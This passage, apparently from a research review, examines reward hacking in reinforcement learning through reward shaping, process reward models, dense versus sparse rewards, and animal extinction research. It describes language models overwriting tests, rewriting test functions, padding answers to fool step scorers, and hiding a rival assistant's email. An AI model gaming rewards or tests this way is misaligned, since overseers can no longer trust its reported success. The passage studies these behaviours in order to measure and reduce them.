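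Every potential between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels out. After *n* moves the sum is γⁿΦ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s*₀). If the attempt goes on forever, discounting shrinks the first term towards zero. If it ends, the designer can give the final state a potential of zero. In both cases the sum is −Φ(*s*₀), so the total reward of every route from the same starting point changes by the same amount, and the best route stays the best.

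For example, suppose a place called Far has a potential of 0, a place called Near has a potential of 10, and γ is 0.9. Moving from Far to Near earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the loop earns nothing. Suppose also that a goal next to Near is worth 20 and ends the attempt. The table compares this scheme with a flat bonus of 9 for every move from Far to Near, starting from Far.

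| Behaviour | Original reward | With the flat bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Near, then to the goal | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 47.4 | 0 |

Under the flat bonus, an agent that never reaches the goal does best. Potential-based shaping leaves both totals at their original values.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The paper traces some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that don't have this form.

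The potential doesn't have to be accurate. If a designer wrongly gives a dead end a high potential, the agent gains reward on entering it and loses the same amount, after discounting, on leaving. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for learners that estimate how much reward each action leads to, adding the shaping rewards has the same effect as starting with estimates based on the potential. Much like prior experience, this kind of shaping influences what the agent tries first, and later rewards can correct it.

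### Loopholes that survive shaping

Potential-based shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). It therefore creates no new best policy, but if the best policy under the original reward is an exploit, that exploit remains the best policy after shaping.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot on a 25-cell grid, where it could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The sensor that determined its reward registered covered cells as clean. Osei added potential-based shaping, which rewarded the robot for moving towards dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin. After 500 episodes of training, the robot covered dirt twice in its final test and delivered none of the four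 patches. Osei's hand-written policy delivered 3.6 patches on average across 20 layouts and scored almost as well on the sensor as one that only covered dirt, but delivery took more steps to discover. Because Osei trained the robot on a single layout and had no unshaped version for comparison, the result does not show whether shaping makes exploits more or less likely.

The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, and training often stops before the agent has found it. Designers may struggle to express advice as a potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful work on robots has used simpler step rewards that lack the guarantee.

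### Experts who tuned rewards by hand

Simpler step rewards are easy to get wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design reward functions this way. All 30 had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research, and 17 were doctoral students.

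The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 time steps as possible without hunger. It was hungry except right after eating, couldn't eat while thirsty, and had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants set four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received a bonus.

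A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have been enough, since all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 percent of the participants shaped the reward, for example by adding a reward for quenching thirst. They tried about four reward functions each on average.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each reward function participants submitted and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as the best policy under the simple reward did. By this test, 83 percent of the functions expressed the task when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners.

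One of the reward functions that failed gave the agent 0.5 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. This worked when the food was close to the water. When the food was in the opposite corner, the agent earned the most reward by staying near the water and going hungry. Walls could make the journey to the food nine steps long, and the agent had only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of completing it without becoming thirsty again. As in CoastRunners, whether the reward function had a loophole depended on where the objects were placed.

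The participants' comments suggest why this happened. Most of them (83 percent) ranked the four situations by how good they were and chose numbers to match. Only 30 percent mentioned rewards adding up over time. But a reinforcement learning agent maximises its total reward, so a mediocre situation that it can stay in for 200 steps may be worth more than a good one that is hard to reach.

Booth and colleagues calculated these percentages from what an ideal learner would do, so they aren't exploit rates. Almost nobody submitted an unshaped reward that could serve as a comparison, and the participants were working quickly on a single task. Still, the study is good evidence that people who add step rewards by intuition often add loopholes too, even when the task needs no step rewards.

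Booth and colleagues also found that the effect of a reward function depends on the learner. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions under several discount factors and learning rates. A function's rank under one setting was at best weakly related to its rank under another. With one function, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99. A comparison of dense and sparse rewards with one algorithm may therefore not hold for another.

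### Models that score each step of an answer

For language models, step rewards often come from a process reward model, a second model that scores each line of working in an answer. Developers train it on solutions in which people or programs have marked the steps as right or wrong. Its scores can show which line of a long answer contains a mistake. But the process reward model also makes mistakes, and because it scores every line, the language model has many chances in each answer to exploit them.

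The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against process reward models when it developed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Its report gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labelling may be unreliable and people can't label enough steps by hand. Third, DeepSeek expected a learned scorer to lead to reward hacking, and retraining the scorer to prevent this would have required more computing and complicated the process. For problems with checkable answers, DeepSeek used rules that checked the final result. The report did not include a controlled comparison of exploit rates.

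Later in 2025, Cheng and colleagues argued in *Stop Summation* that much of the trouble comes from adding the step scores together, as is standard in reinforcement learning. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to a sound step, 0.7 to harmless filler and 0.1 to a mistake. A correct solution in five steps totals 4.5. A five-step solution with one mistake totals 3.7, but two lines of filler raise it to 5.1, so the model can score higher by padding its answer than by fixing the mistake.

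Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score among the steps still to come. In the example, the correct solution is then worth 0.9 and the faulty one 0.1, however much filler it contains. In their experiments, training on sums collapsed almost immediately. Training on the lowest score reached about the same accuracy as training on verified final answers, in 30 percent as many training steps. Exploits declined further when a tenth of the rewards came from verified answers. The sum and the lowest score both gave dense rewards from a learned scorer, so density can't explain why only training on sums collapsed.

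In *Posterior-GRPO* (2025), Fan and colleagues proposed giving step rewards only to programming attempts that also succeed. Impressive reasoning that leads to a broken program then earns nothing. The rule does not protect against a program that fools the tests, since it would count as a success and receive the step rewards.

Another approach, drawn from potential-based shaping, is to reward each step for how much it raises the estimated chance of success. Filler doesn't change the estimate, so it earns nothing. If this estimate (the potential) is set to zero at the end, even text that fools the scorer brings no lasting gain, because the model then loses whatever it gained along the way. However, language model training usually doesn't discount rewards (γ = 1), so the step rewards for every answer to a given problem add up to the same total. In a group-relative update that gives each answer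 one overall score, they would cancel out. They can speed up learning only if the training program also assigns credit to individual steps.

### Direct comparisons of dense and sparse reward

Few experiments have varied reward density and counted exploits. Wong and colleagues did so in their programming environment, where the model could replace the real tests with its own. In the standard version, a program earned the main reward only if it passed every test, while in the dense version it earned a share of that reward for each test it passed.

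The model discovered its first exploit no later under dense reward than under the all-or-nothing rule. The slight, statistically insignificant delay under dense reward came after that discovery. By the end of training, exploits were about equally common under both rules, and the model was only slightly better at honest programming under the dense one. The pattern was similar in runs where Wong and colleagues also used a monitor to detect and discourage exploits.

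Wong and colleagues attribute the smaller advantages of the first 50 exploits under dense reward to a higher average reward. Suppose one of eight programs is an exploit and the other seven are honest attempts that fail. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the exploit's advantage is 2.47. If the honest programs instead earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the tests they pass, and the exploit earns 1, its advantage falls to 1.59. It falls because some honest programs are closer to correct than others. A higher average alone wouldn't lower it, because the update also divides by the spread of the scores. If all seven honest programs had earned 0.4, the exploit's advantage would still have been 2.47.

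Dense reward also made the model's answers suddenly grow in two runs, until all of them hit the length limit. One of these runs used a version of the environment without the loophole, so the breakdown didn't depend on the exploit. Wong and colleagues saw this collapse under the all-or-nothing rule only when a monitor was also in use. They suggest that under partial credit, some reasonable programs scored lower than a long, useless answer to the same problem, so the updates favoured the useless answer.

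This is the most careful comparison so far, but it tests only one kind of reward density. The number of tests passed is a property of the finished program, and the model received a single score at the end under both rules. The same exploit could also earn full reward under either rule, so the experiment couldn't reveal exploits that step rewards create, such as the bicycle agent's circling.

A small student project in 2026 did report such an exploit. Two students trained a tiny network to direct a fixed language model in repairing faulty Python programs. At each step the network chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests or stopping. Under the outcome reward, the network earned 1 if it stopped when all the tests passed, and it solved about 74 percent of 29 evaluation problems. The students then added eight small rewards and penalties to encourage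 careful checking, including 0.05 for each valid new test and 0.02 for the first test run after an edit. All five runs with these step rewards ended with a success rate of zero, although four had earlier reached 80 to 90 percent.

During training, the network with step rewards spent 31 percent of its actions on running tests, compared with 8 or 9 percent without them. It chose to stop only 4 percent of the time, so its attempts lasted more than twice as long as those under the outcome reward. The collapse still occurred when the students changed one of the rewards so that the network couldn't collect it by running the tests repeatedly. Their list of step rewards also had the same gap as the bicycle's reward function. It gave 0.05 for each test that stopped failing but had no penalty for a test that started failing, so the network could in principle have earned reward by breaking a program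 and then repairing it.

Still, five short runs with one set of step rewards are weak evidence. The students did not measure how much each reward contributed to the collapse. The final figure of zero may also exaggerate the collapse, because the network seems to have always taken its most likely action during evaluation. A network that stops on 4 percent of its training steps might then never stop during evaluation.

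The largest experiment found the opposite effect, with exploits 18.7 percent less frequent under dense rewards than under sparse ones. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) trained agents in five purpose-built environments and varied the reward's density, its complexity and how well it matched the true objective. They ran each of the eight combinations 15 times per environment, for 600 runs in all. A good match with the true objective had a larger effect than density, reducing exploits by 31.2 percent, and the two together reduced them slightly more than their separate effects would suggest.

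The researchers don't explain how they identified exploits in these 600 runs, so it is hard to know how far to trust this result. Elsewhere in the paper, three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, and each of the other 13,091 counted as an exploit if at least three of six automatic detectors flagged it. One detector is triggered by sudden jumps in reward. Sparse rewards arrive in sudden jumps, so this detector might flag legitimate attempts more often when reward is sparse. If Shihab and colleagues used the detectors here, part of the density effect could be an artefact. The experiment needs to be repeated with labels that don't depend on the pattern of rewards before the density effect can be treated as strong evidence. In January 2026 they issued a revision of the paper under a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

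### Separating density from accuracy

The studies disagree partly because their step rewards differed in accuracy as well as density. A reward is accurate if behaviour that earns more of it also does more of what the designer wants. The bicycle agent's reward was dense but inaccurate, since the agent could earn it without making progress. A reward for passing tests is more accurate, because a program that passes more tests is usually closer to correct. On the payoff view, accuracy should determine whether an exploit is worth using, and density should mainly affect how quickly the agent learns.

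The pattern of a reward's errors matters as well as their number. Egashira and colleagues found this with verifiers, and Wong and colleagues found it with monitors that penalised suspected exploits. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time and made mistakes at random. These simulated monitors suppressed exploits at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

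An experimenter could vary only the density of rewards by giving the same total reward at different times. Suppose a model solves long sums in five lines, and each correct line earns 0.1 and a correct final answer earns 0.5. In half of the runs, the training program would credit each 0.1 to the line that earned it. In the other half, it would add up the same rewards and credit the total to the whole answer. Any given answer, even an exploit, would earn the same total in both halves, so a difference in exploit rates could not come from a difference in total reward.

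To vary accuracy alone, the experimenter would need two line checkers that reward the same number of lines before training. One would make mistakes at random, and the other would err in favour of lines containing a particular phrase. Combining the two checkers with the two reward times gives four conditions. The final check should have its own loophole in all four, because step rewards might create one exploit while protecting against another.

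| | Reward credited line by line | Same total credited at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Dense, hard to exploit | Sparse, hard to exploit |
| Mistakes triggered by a phrase | Dense, easy to exploit | Sparse, easy to exploit |

The experimenter would record how often the model used the phrase, how often it used the loophole in the final check, when it started using each, and its honest success rate. Each condition would need more than the ten runs Wong and colleagues had, since ten are enough to reliably detect only large differences.

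If accuracy is what matters, the phrase should spread in both conditions of the bottom row and in neither of the top row. It would probably spread sooner with line-by-line credit, because the update would directly reinforce the line containing the phrase. If density itself protects against exploits, the model should use the loophole in the final check less often in the left column, even though the loophole earns the same reward in both columns. The honest success rate would help explain such a result, because line-by-line credit might teach the model to solve the sums before it finds the loophole. The protection would then come from early honest success, as it apparently did when Wong and colleagues used easier problems.

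## Does an exploit that pays only sometimes last longer?

After developers close a loophole, a model may keep trying the exploit. Many exploits earn reward only some of the time, because a judge rejects some of the answers or because the trick is hard to carry out. Animal research suggests that these intermittently rewarded exploits could be the hardest to get rid of. In what psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect, animals rewarded for only some of their responses often keep responding longer after rewards stop than animals rewarded every time.

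### The effect in animals and children

Lloyd Humphreys was one of the first to report the effect, in 1939. According to *Chapter 6* of an online textbook from the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, it became known as Humphreys' paradox. Psychologists at the time believed that a response should last longer the more often it had been paired with reward, but Humphreys found that responses lasted longer when they had been paired with reward less often.

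Animals can keep responding much longer after rewards stop if they were previously rewarded only some of the time. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (Gallistel, 2025) cites an experiment by John Gibbon and colleagues in which animals rewarded after one signal in ten took ten times as many consecutive unrewarded signals to stop responding as animals rewarded after every signal. Because the first group expected only a tenth as many rewards per signal, both groups stopped after missing roughly the same number of expected rewards.

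*Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* found a smaller effect. Children had to learn a rule for a sequence of responses. Those rewarded for every correct response followed the rule 75 percent of the time during training and 51 percent after rewards stopped. Those rewarded only sometimes went from 66 percent to 59 percent.

A variable schedule generally produces more persistence than a fixed one with the same average, although for ratio schedules the difference is more likely when the ratio is high. Leaner schedules of either type also produce more persistence than richer ones. But if training is very short, partial reward can make a response disappear faster.

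### How unrewarded trials could build persistence

Mowrer and Jones proposed that animals persist longer after partial reward because the end of reward is harder to notice. Dyal and Sytsma gave two groups of animals one session of continuous reward and one of partial reward, in opposite orders. The group that had partial reward last persisted longer, as this explanation predicts, since its most recent experience was more like extinction. But Jenkins found in 1962 that partial reward still increased persistence when a period of continuous reward came between it and extinction, so similarity between extinction and the last few rewarded trials can't be the only cause.

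Abram Amsel proposed that partial reward turns frustration into a cue to continue. An animal on partial reward often feels frustrated and then gets food on a later trial, so it learns that frustration comes before food. An animal on continuous reward first feels frustrated when extinction begins, so it hasn't learned this. The theory explains why larger rewards make animals give up sooner after continuous reward but later after partial reward. In Amsel's account, missing a larger reward is more frustrating, which makes animals trained on continuous reward quit, while those trained on partial reward have learned to keep going when frustrated.

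E. J. Capaldi thought that animals persist because they remember streaks of unrewarded trials, rather than because of frustration. He and Waters trained three groups of rats to run down an alley. One group got food on all five of its trials, and another on all ten. The third got no food on its first five trials and food on the next five, and it kept running after the food stopped for longer than continuous reward would predict. Frustration is an unlikely reason, because these rats had not yet learned to expect food when they went without it. On Capaldi's account, the sixth trial taught them that food can follow five failures. His account also explains why variable schedules produce more persistence, since they teach an animal that food can follow streaks of many different lengths.

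Capaldi's theory does not easily explain an experiment by Hill and Spear, who gave their animals only one extinction trial a day. A short-term memory of earlier failures should have faded overnight, and animals trained on leaner schedules should then have given up sooner, but they did not.

Each explanation has some support, and more than one may be right. All of them require the animal to learn more from an unrewarded trial than that the response is worth less. This matters for artificial learners because the simplest ones only lower their estimate of the response's value.

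### Nevin's objection

The psychologist John Nevin argued that richer reward makes behaviour more resistant to change, and that extinction is a misleading test of this. His behavioural momentum theory compares the rate of responding to the velocity of a moving object and the rate of reward to its mass. By this theory, a fair test disturbs the behaviour while rewards continue. In *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, people worked on two schedules, one of which gave rewards more often. The experimenters then replaced the computer mouse with a stiff button that took more effort to press. Responding usually, but not always, held up better on the schedule with more frequent rewards. Larger rewards made no consistent difference.

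The theory can still accommodate the partial reinforcement effect, because stopping a rich schedule is a bigger change than stopping a lean one. A formula in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* includes both influences. Without its terms for other sources of reward, it becomes

log₁₀(*B*ₜ/*B*₀) = −*t*(*c* + *dr*) / √*r*

Here *B*₀ is the rate of responding before extinction, *B*ₜ is the rate after *t* sessions of extinction, and *r* is the rate of reward before extinction. The constant *c* is the effect of breaking the link between response and reward, and *d* is the effect of noticing that rewards have stopped. A higher *r* makes behaviour more persistent through the division by √*r*, but less persistent through the term *dr*.

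If *c* is 1 and *d* is 0.01, the formula predicts that after three sessions without reward, an animal that used to earn 25 rewards an hour will respond at 18 percent of its earlier rate. The prediction is 25 percent for an animal that used to earn 100 rewards an hour and 10 percent for one that used to earn 900. With these constants, more frequent reward increases persistence up to a point and then reduces it. This pattern could reconcile Nevin's results with the older ones, but a formula with adjustable constants can fit many patterns.

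Another reply is that the result can depend on the design of the experiment. Studies that compare separate groups usually find the partial reinforcement effect, but some that give the same subject both schedules find the reverse. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, compared two studies of the second type. In one, rats learned to press one lever after a signal that always led to food and another lever after a signal that led to food half the time. The rats showed the usual effect. In the other, by Svartdal, people had to give the same type of response to both signals, and they kept responding longer to the signal that had been followed by reward more often. Svartdal suggested that each schedule had changed how long people persisted on the other. Lowe and colleagues built a model that reproduced both results, and in it the difference came from whether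 each signal had its own response.

It is also unclear whether the effect depends on the chance of reward per trial or the number of rewards per minute. Earlier work with rats found the effect even when rewards per minute of signal were equal. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) matched this rate in mice by shortening the partially rewarded signals. In two extinction experiments, the chance of reward then did not affect how quickly responding to the signals declined.

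According to momentum theory, a behaviour's persistence depends on all the rewards in a setting, whatever earned them. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that rewarding a better alternative should therefore reduce an unwanted behaviour but make what remains of it more persistent, and notes that clinicians have documented this pattern.

### Why simple value learning predicts the reverse

Consider an agent that keeps one number, *V*, for the value of an exploit, and corrects it by a fraction α of the prediction error after every attempt. If the exploit earns 1 each time, *V* settles at 1. If it earns 1 half the time, *V* settles around 0.5. Once the loophole closes, every attempt earns 0, so each one multiplies *V* by 1 − α. After *n* attempts,

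*V*ₙ = *V*₀(1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.1 and a rule that the agent stops when *V* falls below 0.1, an agent whose *V* starts at 1 stops after 22 attempts, and one whose *V* starts at 0.5 stops after 16. Changing the learning rate or the threshold doesn't reverse the order, because the smaller value always starts closer to the threshold. Gallistel regards the partial reinforcement effect as the hardest result for this family of models to explain.

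An agent can reproduce the effect if it estimates how likely it is that the loophole has closed. Suppose it has learned that an open loophole yields reward with probability *p*, and it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against closure. A failure has probability 1 − *p* if the loophole is open and probability 1 if it is closed. By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds of closure by 1/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.5, the odds double with each failure, and closure becomes the more likely explanation after ten failures.

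| Chance that the exploit paid | Failures before the value learner stops | Failures before the change detector stops |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21 | 3 |
| 50% | 16 | 10 |
| 20% | 7 | 31 |

For small chances, halving *p* roughly doubles the number of failures the change detector needs, much as Gibbon and colleagues found in animals.

*A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* describes a fuller version of such an agent. The agent keeps separate expectations for several hidden situations and a belief about which one it is in. When rewards stop after continuous reward, the surprise is large enough that the agent infers a new situation and quickly learns new expectations. After partial reward, this switch is harder to trigger. In simulations, the model also reproduced Jenkins's result, in which a period of continuous reward comes between partial reward and the end of rewards.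 Only one of the five rival models reproduced the effect in either experiment, and that model also infers hidden situations.

Under this explanation, an animal that treats extinction as a new situation keeps its old expectations, so the response can come back later. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* argues that if partial reward makes an animal treat training and extinction as one situation, the response should return less. An exploit rewarded only intermittently might then take longer to remove but be less likely to reappear.

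A language model could detect such a change if its prompt included the results of its earlier attempts. Roth and colleagues found that models with memory of earlier games almost always exploited again after doing so once, but the exploit was still available, so this is not evidence about extinction. In ordinary training, each attempt starts without a record of the others, so any persistence has to come from the weights.

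### When training picks up an intermittent exploit

An exploit can persist only if the model learns it in the first place. In group-relative training, that happens when the exploit earns more on average than the other answers in its group. Let *a* be the chance that the exploit pays, *s* the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and *h* the share of attempts that use the exploit. If both earn the same reward when they succeed, the exploit's average margin over the group is

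(1 − *h*)(*a* − *s*)

The margin is positive whenever *a* is greater than *s*. While exploits are rare, *s* is nearly equal to the honest success rate, so an intermittent exploit spreads if it earns reward more often than honest work succeeds. Only the average reward matters in this calculation, so irregular rewards give the exploit no extra advantage.

The payoff probability also affects how fast an exploit spreads. With *s* at 20 percent and *h* held fixed, an exploit that pays 90 percent of the time has seven times the margin of one that pays 30 percent of the time. After the same number of training steps, the more reliable exploit will usually make up a larger share of attempts.

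### When every attempt fails in the same way

In group-relative training, an exploit can persist for a reason unrelated to detecting change. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem use an exploit when its loophole closes. All eight now earn 0, which equals the group's average, so the update changes nothing. If this happens on every problem and there is no other reward term, the model never unlearns the exploit, however many times it fails. Subtracting the same penalty from every exploit attempt wouldn't help, since the group's average would fall by the same amount.

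Unlearning requires an occasional honest success. The table assumes that honest attempts succeed 20 percent of the time.

| Share of attempts using the closed exploit | Groups of eight with at least one reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 99% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 0% |

In a simple model where the update follows the average reward and doesn't divide by the spread of scores, the log-odds of using the exploit fall at a rate proportional to *sh*(1 − *h*). The probability of using the exploit then takes about eight times as long to fall to 50 percent from 99 percent as it does from 90 percent. From 99.9 percent, it takes about 76 times as long as from 90 percent.

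An exploit that is always rewarded should last longer after the loophole is closed than one that is rewarded only sometimes, which is the reverse of the prediction from animal research. The model tends to use a consistently rewarded exploit in more of its attempts before anyone closes the loophole, which leaves fewer honest attempts for the update to reinforce. The same prediction applies to the value learner for a different reason, since it learns from every failure, whereas a group-relative update can't learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

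Real training programs often have other reward terms. Some penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting version, which would gradually bring back its earlier behaviour. A reward for clean formatting would create reward differences within a group, but these would weaken the exploit only if exploit attempts were worse formatted than honest ones.

### Loopholes closed after learning

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 follow a model after it has lost an exploit. *Countdown-Code* reports that true success recovered when models that had learned an exploit before reinforcement learning were then penalized for using it. Penalties work in a group-relative update only if some attempts avoid them, so these models must still have been producing some answers without the exploit. The result does not show what would happen if a model used the exploit in every attempt.

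In an experiment from the same paper, the training prompt told two Qwen models that they could override the test, and they did so in nearly 100 percent of attempts. When the researchers removed that sentence for testing, the exploit almost disappeared. A change in surroundings had a similar effect on rats. Welker and McAuley found that rats gave up faster when their chamber changed at the same time as the food stopped than when only the food stopped. But the Qwen models had learned to exploit when told about the loophole, which is different from learning that the exploit no longer pays.

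*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied repeated patching in simulations that added new rules after models had found loopholes, much as legislators do. It extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments. Scores levelled off early, but the number of loopholes found kept growing. Exploitation continued unless a patch repaired the reward function itself, because many patches restricted an exploit's wording but not its mechanism. Loopholes found through reinforcement learning survived longer against an evolving set of patches than those found by EvoPrompt, a method that searches for better prompts. The surviving exploits were still earning reward, so their survival isn't resistance to extinction.

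*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that could rewrite the function that tested its programs, an exploit that succeeded only some of the time. Most of the model's early attempts failed, and it largely gave them up, but it later returned to the exploit. This is compatible with the payoff condition, since an exploit that the model carries out badly may earn less than honest work at first and more later. It also shows that a period of failure doesn't necessarily remove an exploit for good. But the researchers did not set the chance of success, which depended on the model's skill and so changed during training.

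The judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments also accepted exploits only part of the time, but the researchers did not close the loopholes to see how long the exploits lasted. No published experiment seems to have set an exploit's payoff probability, let a language model learn the exploit, and then closed the loophole.

### An experiment with controlled payoffs

Such an experiment could use problems on which honest attempts succeed 20 percent of the time. Separate copies of one model would train with an exploit that the program rewards with a probability of 100, 60 or 30 percent. Each copy should train under only one schedule, since Svartdal's result suggests that two schedules can influence each other in the same learner.

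In half of the runs, the experimenter would close the loophole after a fixed number of training steps. In the other half, they would close it once exploits reached 80 percent of attempts. They would then count the steps until exploits fell below 10 percent. The model's honest skill could also change while it is exploiting, so the experimenter would need to test each copy's honest success rate just before closing the loophole.

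If persistence depends only on how many honest successes remain, the exploit that was always rewarded should last longest when exploits are closed at a fixed step. When they are closed at 80 percent, reward probability should make no difference among copies with equal honest skill. If the exploit rewarded 30 percent of the time still lasted longer in those runs, language models would have something like the partial reinforcement extinction effect in their weights. Adding one correct honest answer to every group after the closure would directly test the role of identical scores, because every group would then contain an answer to reinforce.

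A second version would not update the model's weights. The model would play a long series of short games with all earlier results in its prompt, and after 50 games the exploit would stop working without notice. A model that behaved like the change detector above would stop trying the exploit after about 8 failures if it had worked 60 percent of the time, and after about 20 if it had worked 30 percent. A model that only tracked the exploit's average reward would stop sooner with the 30 percent exploit than with the 60 percent one.

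## Does exploit-seeking carry over to new tasks?

A model that learns to overwrite a test file may have learned only that trick, or it may have become more likely to look for exploits in general. Developers can repair the test file once they notice the problem, but a general tendency would be harder to deal with because it would also appear in tasks where exploits had never been rewarded. Animal researchers have studied the related question of whether an animal that has worked hard for one reward will work harder for others.

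### Effort that comes before reward

If two responses earn the same food, a rat usually chooses the easier one. Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, proposed that this dislike of effort can change. When effort regularly comes before reward, the feeling of effort takes on some of the reward's appeal, much as a tone does when it regularly comes before food. Effort then becomes less unpleasant in other tasks too. Rewarding easy work has the opposite effect.

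In an experiment by Wenrich and colleagues (1967), some rats got food after every run down an alley and others after every fifteenth run. All the rats then learned to press a lever that gave food on every press. When the food stopped, the rats that had been fed every fifteenth run were more persistent in pressing the lever. McCuller, Wong and Amsel (1976) found that the effect also carried over from lever to alley.

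The partial reinforcement effect could explain both results. Eisenberger and three colleagues varied how hard rats had to press a lever, in order to separate the effect of effort from that of unrewarded responses. Rats that had to press hard would sometimes press too weakly and get nothing, so the researchers paired each one with a rat that could press lightly and required that partner to make the same number of extra presses. After this training, the hard-pressing rats ran back and forth in a runway at a much higher rate than their partners once running no longer produced food.

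In a later experiment, rats chose between a stiff lever that produced two food pellets and a light one that produced one. Next, in a runway, one group got food for every round trip and another for every fifth. Two control groups got free food at the same times as the first two. Back at the levers, only the rats that had made five trips for each reward chose the stiff lever more often than before, and the change lasted for all 12 test sessions. Rats that had received free food just as rarely did not change, so scarce food alone was not enough to cause the change.

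The effect also depended on what the earlier reward had required. Children who earned points for accurate reading later produced more accurate drawings and stories, while those who earned points for speed wrote their stories faster. In another experiment, one experimenter asked students to find five differences between each pair of cartoons, and another asked them to find only one. The students later wrote longer and better essays for the first experimenter than for the second. So people seem to learn both a general willingness to work and when to apply it.

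### Two experiments on cheating

Eisenberger and Masterson (1983) tested whether such training would also make people more honest. One group of college students had to solve difficult mathematics problems and find subtle differences between pictures, a second group got easier versions, and a third got no training. All the students then worked silently on anagrams that were almost impossible to solve in the time allowed. After each anagram, the experimenters showed them the answer, and the students marked whether they had found it. They never had to write down a solution, so they could easily cheat, and a high score suggested cheating.

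Most of the students cheated, but those who had worked on the difficult problems falsely claimed fewer solutions than the others. Eisenberger and Shank (1985) repeated the result with a different measure of cheating. Eisenberger suggests that people who find effort less unpleasant concentrate on the work rather than the reward, and so feel less drawn to shortcuts.

These experiments are not strong evidence. Both came from the same research group, and the 1992 review gives neither the number of students nor the size of the difference. The explanation is also open to doubt. Students who had just struggled with hard problems may have seen failure as normal and so felt less need to claim success. Other psychologists have argued that effort temporarily uses up self-control, which would predict more cheating right after hard work.

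### Hard problems, with and without a loophole

Most students in the cheating experiments cheated on the anagrams, which they could almost never solve honestly. In that respect they behaved like language models, which exploit more when they train on hard problems, even though the two findings seem to conflict. The difference is that the students' earlier training rewarded hard work and apparently offered no easy way to fake it, whereas the models could earn reward from an exploit while they were still learning.

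It may also matter whether honest effort eventually succeeded. Eisenberger and Leonard (1980) gave one group of students difficult anagrams, some of which they solved. Each student in a second group had a partner in the first, and got an easy anagram when the partner had solved one and an unsolvable anagram when the partner had failed. Both groups therefore succeeded equally often, but only the first group succeeded through hard work. That group later persisted longer at a different, unsolvable task, an effect that frequent failure alone did not produce.

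Language models, too, have to succeed at a difficult task before training can strengthen the behaviour. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes agents in a game where a familiar key usually works, but the evidence sometimes favours a hammer. When one in 23 decisions in the agents' earlier training text showed the switch to the hammer, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned to make it. Reinforcement learning then closed 83 percent of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of using the key instead and did more harm than good.

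A model doesn't find effort unpleasant in any sense that these experiments measure, so Eisenberger's mechanism may not apply to models as it does to people. Researchers could still measure a rough counterpart, such as how long a model tries to solve a problem honestly before it turns to an exploit.

There is better evidence that good conduct can carry over when developers reward it directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. After 100 training steps, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed more of these traits in subjects outside its training and resisted prompts meant to give it a harmful personality. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried, perhaps because those models had less room to improve or needed better training data. Because the experiment rewarded honesty itself, it doesn't show that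 rewarding hard work makes a model honest.

### Exploit rates before and after reinforcement learning

If training teaches a general readiness to exploit, models should exploit more after reinforcement learning, even in unfamiliar tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings to test this, three of which involve programming or a command line.

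In another task, a customer service model has to send each customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers record an exploit if the model withholds the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. In a second, the model has to record sales but can reach its quota only by including an invalid one. In a third, it sorts a user's emails, one of which recommends a better email assistant. The researchers measure how much more often the model hides this email than a similar one recommending a better assistant for a chat program.

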